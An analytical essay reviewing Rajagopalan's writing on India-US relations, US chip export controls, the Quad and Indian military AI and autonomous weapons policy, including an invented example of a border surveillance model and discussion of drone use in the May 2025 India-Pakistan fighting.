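Defence ties were sturdy too. The Lowy Institute's *Can Quad regain momentum after India-US reset* found that military exercises continued through the trade dispute and talks on producing jet engines together stayed active. But those talks had not yet produced any engines, although General Electric had already submitted its application by January 2023. In the run-up to the Quad ministers' meeting of May 2026, Washington also invited India to join Pax Silica, its initiative on supply chains for AI and semiconductors, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The Centrality of India-US Ties in Shaping Quad's Future* (2026). Rajagopalan was therefore broadly right about the direction of the relationship, but it was less secure than she thought.

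### Do chip controls slow China's AI?

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, a Taiwanese company makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. This gives the United States and a few allies control over steps that China cannot easily replace. In October 2022 the US government barred sales to China of chips above a set performance level and of equipment for making advanced chips. Biden's national security adviser described the aim as "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, in a speech quoted in CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

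Every version of the rules left gaps. After the first, Nvidia sold China chips with slower connections between them, which were legal until Washington tightened the limits in October 2023. Chinese companies could also buy large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, until new controls in December 2024, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

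Rajagopalan wrote about the US chip controls after a further revision in March 2024, which also covered laptops containing the restricted chips. *AI Chips for China Face Additional US Restrictions* (The Diplomat, 2024) accepts the American reason for the controls, that advanced AI could help China's armed forces plan, make decisions and jam signals. Much of what the column reports is discouraging, though it does not say whether the controls work. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, had produced fairly advanced chips for Huawei despite the restrictions. Shanghai was subsidising new production lines, and Beijing was phasing American processors out of government computers. ASML's chief executive warned that cutting China off would force it to innovate.

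Later evidence on the controls is mixed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model close to the best American ones of the time. It had trained the underlying model on about 2,000 of the Nvidia chips with slower connections, so the gap in the first rules mattered. But DeepSeek's founder had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The controls probably raised Chinese companies' costs and limited how many large models they could train and run, without preventing good results.

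Rajagopalan forecast that the United States was unlikely to relax the controls while its rivalry with China lasted, because "political interests will ultimately trump" commercial ones. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the previous rules allowed, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The rivalry had not ended, so the forecast was wrong. She had assumed that an American president would treat the chips as a security matter first, but Trump was willing to bargain with them.

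Her 2023 paper is more useful on the side effects of export controls. It recommends that the Quad limit the harm to partners and help companies that China punishes in return, such as the American memory maker Micron. India faced such harm in January 2025, when Biden issued a rule that would have capped how many advanced AI chips it could import, although India was a Quad partner and the rule was mainly meant to keep chips from China. Trump's administration scrapped the rule in May, before the caps took effect.

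### India's hesitation on hard security

In April 2024 Rajagopalan wrote in The Diplomat that ties between India and Australia were growing impressively fast, but that New Delhi's "hesitance on hard security issues" might hold them back. Hard security covers military matters such as planning, exercises and the use of force, rather than supply chains or disaster relief. In August 2023 she had asked why India only observed Talisman Sabre, the large exercise that Australia and the United States run every two years. India took part in the next one, in 2025. Lack of diplomatic contact is not the obstacle, as Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, counted 28 in-person meetings with her Indian counterpart in four years in May 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *The Quad dividend for Australia and India*.

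Defenders of India's "strategic autonomy", its policy of avoiding alliances so that it can decide each question for itself, consider such hesitation sensible. Modern Diplomacy's *US–China Engagement, the Quad and India's Strategic Calculus* (2026) notes that India has signed agreements with the United States on military logistics, secure communications and mapping data, but argues that it should not plan on "assumptions of permanent alignment". Kumar argues in *As Asia's strategic landscape evolves, what is the Quad's purpose?* (2026) that India cannot let a group focused on reacting to China define its ties with China. India is the only Quad member with a land border with China, so a crisis over Taiwan could lead to fighting in the Himalayas.

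American policy has strengthened their case. Trump and Xi announced a more stable relationship in May 2026, and Chenoy (2026), in *Quad and India take second place as US, China cement ties*, argued that Washington keeps India in an unequal position. Rajagopalan's best reply is that autonomy takes strength, and India cannot match China's forces alone. That is a good argument for exercises and shared surveillance, which India can stop if Washington changes course, but a weaker one for promises about what India would do in a war.

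### The Quad after 2024

Since moving to ASPI, Rajagopalan has pressed the whole Quad to do what she had earlier asked of India. In *When its foreign ministers meet this week, let the Quad step up* (Bassi and Rajagopalan, 2025), she and Justin Bassi, ASPI's executive director, called it "unwise" for the group to describe itself as unrelated to security and wanted it to start "edging into the realm of defence". They also warned against giving up long-term interests for short-term economic gain.

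The ministers moved some way towards this in July 2025, when they cut the agenda to maritime security, economic security, critical technology and emergency assistance. It had previously ranged from climate change to cancer. But the leaders' summit due in India that year did not take place, after months of quarrels over tariffs, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Quad Returns* recounts.

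By May 2026 the Quad's leaders had not met for almost two years, and commentators were dismissing the group. Chellaney (2026), in *What's the purpose of the Quad?*, blamed a lack of political will and argued that the Quad had become marginal to Trump's strategy as he sought an accommodation with Beijing. Bassi and Rajagopalan disagreed in The Strategist's *No, the Quad isn't dead. This week's foreign ministers' meeting proves it* (2026), arguing that the group was becoming more valuable as China grew stronger, "including to the US". They wanted defence and technology ministers to meet as well, and called leaders' meetings "icing on the cake".

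The foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 26 May and announced a joint effort on maritime surveillance. The German Marshall Fund's *The Quad Is Back* (2026) saw tangible progress on surveillance and on critical minerals and technology. The leaders finally met in Manila on 17 November. Hindustan Times' *Beyond the optics of a quiet Quad* (2026) described the summit as brief and largely overlooked, but credited it with practical steps on surveillance, logistics, cybersecurity and energy.

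Bassi and Rajagopalan were right that the Quad had survived, and surveillance and logistics are close to the defence work they had asked for. Their claim about its value to the United States is harder to judge. Days after the New Delhi meeting, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, said in a speech that a balance of power in Asia was a core American aim. Mohan (2026), in *India, the United States and the Idea of a Balanced Asia*, found this encouraging. Chellaney had already discounted such support as rhetoric, and a short summit on the sidelines of another meeting is weak evidence against his view.

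## Military AI and autonomous weapons, 2021 to 2026

Rajagopalan has published much less on military AI than on space or the Quad. Most of her military AI work is co-written or introduces other people's chapters, so it is hard to establish her own position on some questions, such as whether to ban autonomous weapons. The clearest statement is *A renewed focus on emerging technologies*, an article she wrote with Nishant Rajeev and Anit Mukherjee for The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, in late November 2023. They argue that technology is "not a silver bullet" and that India's armed forces will have to change their organisation and doctrine to benefit from it.

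In 2019 the Indian government set up a Defence AI Council to give direction on military AI and a Defence AI Project Agency to run projects, according to Digital Watch's *India deploys AI to modernise its military operations*. The air force had its own AI programme, and the navy had a plan for unmanned vessels and aircraft. The article raises the question of whether the forces could make good use of what such programmes produced.

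### What a surveillance model would need

The three authors want more jointness, meaning that the army, navy and air force plan and fight together using shared systems. They also want officers to be able to make careers as technical specialists, the forces to share data with civilians, and the defence ministry to bring in technologists.

An invented example shows why each of these matters. Suppose India wants a machine-learning model that finds Chinese missile launchers in pictures of the Himalayan border. It would learn from thousands of pictures in which people have marked the launchers. Army drones photograph the border from low altitude, and air force aircraft photograph it from much higher up. The navy has pictures too, because its submarine-hunting patrol planes flew over Ladakh during the 2020 crisis.

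A model trained only on the army's pictures will probably do badly on the navy's, since a launcher looks different from another height and through another sensor. Pooling the pictures helps only if the services label them the same way. If the army marks each type of launcher and the air force just marks "vehicle", somebody has to relabel the air force's pictures. It takes less work to agree on labels before each service builds its own system.

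The model will also get worse after delivery, as the PLA changes its camouflage or snow covers ground that was bare in the training pictures. Someone has to notice the decline, collect new pictures and have the model retrained. Indian officers usually change posts every two or three years, so many would leave just as they had learned to do this. Specialist careers would help, but only if the forces also changed their promotion rules, which favour officers who have commanded units.

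Many of the engineers who can build such a model work for companies and universities, and they cannot train it on pictures they are not allowed to see. The forces could let them work inside a secure building, or remove locations and dates from the pictures first, though the model could use that information.

Finally, the ministry has to know what it is buying. Suppose a company offers a model that finds 95% of launchers and raises a false alarm on 2% of other pictures. If 10 of every day's 10,000 pictures show a launcher, the model will find nine or ten of them and raise about 200 false alarms, so about one alert in 22 will be real. A technologist would ask about the false alarms, which an official without technical training might overlook because the 95% sounds good, and would want to test the model on pictures from a winter that wasn't in its training data.

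The army may have used AI successfully without most of these reforms in at least one case. Manoj Joshi, writing for ORF, reports that the head of India's nuclear forces credited AI prediction tools with helping the army counter a Chinese attempt to overwhelm Indian positions at Yangtse, near Tawang, in December 2022. Observers had assumed that the United States had warned India. If the general is right, a single service can get useful results from AI on a stretch of border it knows well. But his account doesn't show how much the tools added to ordinary intelligence.

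### What India has changed since

The article developed an argument that the same three people had made four months earlier. In their introduction to *Momentous Changes*, a collection of essays on India's defence reforms, Mukherjee, Rajagopalan and Rajeev (2023) wrote that new technology could turn a "personnel-intensive" military into a "technology-centric" one, and that the pressing issue was "translating capacity into capability". They were hopeful about the post of Chief of Defence Staff, which Modi had created in 2019 with orders to set up joint theatre commands, where one officer controls the army, navy and air force units in a region.

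The editors acknowledged that the collection did not cover military education or Agnipath, the recruitment scheme under which most new soldiers leave after four years. Both affect whether the forces can train and keep technical staff, so the call for specialists in the newspaper article partly addresses this omission.

The collection's sharpest criticism of India's approach to AI comes from another contributor, Shimona Mohan, then a researcher at ORF, who described the military's attitude to responsible AI as "passive observation". A government think tank had published a two-part report on responsible AI for civilian use, but the idea had made little progress in the armed forces. Rajagopalan chaired the session on emerging technologies at the book's launch, according to the programme published by ORF (2023), but this does not show that she shares Mohan's view.

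The military has since become more active. In October 2024 it launched a framework for judging whether AI systems are reliable, safe, secure, transparent and fair. CLAWS, an Indian army think tank, considers this "notably ahead" of what the United States and China have. This claim is doubtful for the United States, because the Pentagon has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012 and adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020.

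In March 2026, Pubby reported on a new AI policy for all three services (*Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare*, 2026). Like the 2023 article, the policy calls for close work with industry and universities. In October, the Integrated Defence Staff, the joint headquarters that drew up the policy, signed an agreement with the Indian AI company Sarvam. The agreement covers research, training and decision support (Hindustan Times, *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities*, 2026) and applies to all three services (IANS, *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects*, 2026). Giving Sarvam's engineers operational data would be a harder step for the services.

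Theatre commands have moved more slowly. The defence minister declared 2025 the "year of reforms", but Tarapore (2026), in *Tactical Successes and Strategic Challenges in Indian Defense Policy*, calls it the year of reforms "that wasn't". The services did publish several joint doctrines, including one for cyber operations. But in August 2025 the air force chief said publicly that nobody should pressure the forces into joint structures, according to press clippings from DRDO, the defence ministry's research organisation. The services could still agree on common data formats while they dispute the command structure, which would give the surveillance model most of the benefits of jointness.

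### The risk in sharing data

*India's Cyber Vulnerabilities Grow*, which Rajagopalan published in the same month as the article in The Hindu, described how poorly Indian institutions protect the data they already have. A seller on a criminal forum was asking $80,000 for what he said were the identity and passport records of 815 million Indians. He claimed to have taken them from the Indian Council of Medical Research, and one of the samples he shared contained 100,000 records. A year earlier, ransomware had crippled services at AIIMS, one of the country's leading hospitals.

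She attributes this to India building digital services faster than it learned to secure them. The Diplomat column cites a survey in which 40% of Indian cybersecurity teams were understaffed, and she calls for a "cybersecurity-first attitude". Her examples are civilian, but the problem also applies to military AI. An enemy who steals a model's training images learns what it can recognise and therefore how to hide from it. If he can alter the images, he can train the model to ignore a particular vehicle.

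The column and the article are therefore in tension, since giving data to more civilians creates more places from which to steal it. The forces can reconcile the two by sharing data selectively and checking the security of every company that receives it. But that needs skilled security staff, who she says are scarce in India.

### Her writing on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Rajagopalan wrote a chapter on them with Samyak Rai Leekha and Pulkit Mohan, two colleagues at ORF. The chapter appears in *Future Warfare and Technology*, a collection that Rajagopalan (2022) edited for ORF and the journal Global Policy.

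The chapter reports three legal objections to autonomous weapons. The weapons may fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers, and they may cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Critics also doubt that they can satisfy the rule that governments must check whether a new weapon complies with international law. This rule is especially hard to apply to a weapon that learns, because retraining it after the review in effect produces a different weapon.

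Supporters reply that these weapons can take risks in place of soldiers, are not swayed by emotion, and could operate where there are few civilians, such as at sea. The last point is a good reason to restrict where states may use autonomous weapons rather than ban them all.

The three authors do not take a side. They blame rivalry between the major powers for the lack of progress in the UN expert group on LAWS, which has met since 2017 under the CCW. As a first step, they suggest political agreements on openness, information sharing and hotlines between military headquarters. This resembles Rajagopalan's gradual approach to rules for space. They also want companies and campaign groups to have a central part in shaping the rules, since much of the technology is civilian.

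In the introduction to a second collection two years later, *Future Warfare and Critical Technologies*, Rajagopalan and Patil (2024) mention the "growing chorus" for a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons because of their "purported" violation of humanitarian law. "Purported" suggests that they were not convinced, but one word in a joint introduction is weak evidence. They add that several countries are trying to deploy such technologies as quickly as possible.

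### India's position on rules

India is developing autonomous weapons. According to Mondaq (2026), a parliamentary committee has confirmed that DRDO and state-owned arms companies are researching them. The 2026 policy formally endorses them, along with drone swarms.

In the Geneva talks, India has called a binding treaty on autonomous weapons premature, a stance that Bharadwaj and Bhatt (2024) examine in *India’s Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In December 2023 it was one of four countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on the subject, which it said would duplicate the work in Geneva. It has also not endorsed the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023, a voluntary set of commitments on testing, training and the ability to switch a system off. India probably doesn't object to the content, because its own framework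 includes much the same measures.

This is hard to reconcile with India's position on space, where it preferred binding law and abstained on a voluntary test ban. A simpler explanation that fits both cases is that India does not want to accept limits before it has caught up. Rajagopalan gave much the same reason for the 2019 anti-satellite test.

Other developing countries have drawn the opposite conclusion. Argentina, Nigeria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone were among those that proposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2022. Countries that don't expect to build advanced weapons have little to lose from a treaty and may one day face those weapons. In her introduction to the 2022 collection, Rajagopalan notes that uneven technological development has influenced the debate over rules, but she does not say what poorer countries should ask for.

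India has recently become more active in diplomacy on military AI. It co-sponsored the first informal UN exchanges on the subject, in Geneva in June 2026, according to Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*. In November it called for human oversight of AI in war, as Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reported.

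The CCW talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. In November 2023 the member states told the expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the rules would be binding. This is compatible with the gradual approach in the 2022 chapter. If the rules are to include human oversight, India will have to be more specific about what it requires.

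The 2026 policy promises "meaningful human oversight", but a person who approves every strike may still provide little of it. *Automation Bias in Military Decision-Making* (Shaw, 2026) treats automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests, as an emerging risk for India's forces. The surveillance model could cause this problem or its opposite. Only one in 22 of its alerts is real, so operators may start to ignore them. If engineers improve the model until nearly every alert is real, operators may stop checking and miss the remaining errors.

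### How much drones changed in May 2025

On 7 May 2025 India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. Both countries used large numbers of drones in the four days of fighting that followed. India's drones included loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it. Soon afterwards an industry group said that India might spend up to $470 million on drones over the next one to two years, about three times the earlier rate, according to Onmanorama (2025).

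Some analysts think the results of using drones do not justify the enthusiasm for them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis* looks at India's use of loitering munitions against Pakistani air defences. Judging by public data, the drones disabled an almost negligible number of systems relative to the number launched. The article predicts that missiles that home in on radar signals will play a larger part in attacking air defences next time. A commentary in Deccan Herald argues that drones became so important in Ukraine because the country lacked aircraft, tanks and artillery. On that view, a better-equipped army should be careful about copying Ukraine.

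Both arguments support the claim that technology is no silver bullet. But counting destroyed radars probably understates the effect of drones. In the 2024 collection, Zachary Kallenborn, an American specialist on drone warfare, points out that Russia's cheap drones forced Ukraine to keep air defences near power stations and away from the front, even though Ukraine shot most of the drones down. A defender who fires expensive missiles at cheap drones may also run short of missiles to use against aircraft. Indian officials said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones on one night in May 2025, possibly to test India's air defences, which drones can do without hitting anything.

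### Whether autonomy speeds up escalation

Drones can make it easier to start a conflict. Basrur (2025) argues in *The Use of Drones Marks a New Phase in India-Pakistan Hostilities* that they allow precise, deniable strikes but also raise the risk of miscalculation. India's Chief of Defence Staff said in August 2025 that governments had become more willing to use force because short conflicts could achieve political aims (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor*, 2025). But losing a drone puts less pressure on a government to retaliate than losing a pilot.

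Another danger of autonomy is that fighting may spread before anyone can stop it. Shivane (2026), a retired Indian general, warns of escalation that "no single nation can unilaterally arrest". Kallenborn describes one way this could begin. Drones in a swarm share information, so if one mistakes a school bus for a tank, the others may attack it too. If the other side's weapons also respond automatically, the two sides could exchange fire several times before a commander understands the first mistake.

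People still made the main decisions in the May 2025 conflict, so it does not settle the matter. The fighting ended after Pakistan's director of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart on 10 May. This supports the 2022 chapter's recommendation of hotlines, but a telephone call would be too slow to stop an exchange that lasts seconds. To deal with such an exchange, states would need to agree on limits in advance, such as keeping autonomous weapons away from a disputed border.

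Restraint is difficult for India while China pursues warfare built around AI, which Chinese strategists call "intelligentised" warfare. In her chapter on China's nuclear forces in the 2024 collection, Rajagopalan quotes Xi's call in October 2022 to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". She cites it as a possible reason for China's nuclear expansion, though it is better evidence of China's plans for AI and drones.

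Her 2022 chapter with Leekha and Pulkit Mohan explains how new technologies could make nuclear war more likely. If a government fears a surprise attack that it cannot detect in time, it may prepare to launch its missiles on warning, before the enemy's missiles land. A country with a small arsenal may build more weapons so that some survive an attack. Cyberattacks on early-warning satellites would make both reactions more likely.

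In her own chapter, Rajagopalan uses the example of China's DF-26 missile, which has a range of about 4,000 kilometres and can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Indian leaders could not be sure which kind an incoming missile carried. AI might detect the launch sooner and predict where the missile would land, but it could not identify the warhead if both versions looked the same from outside.
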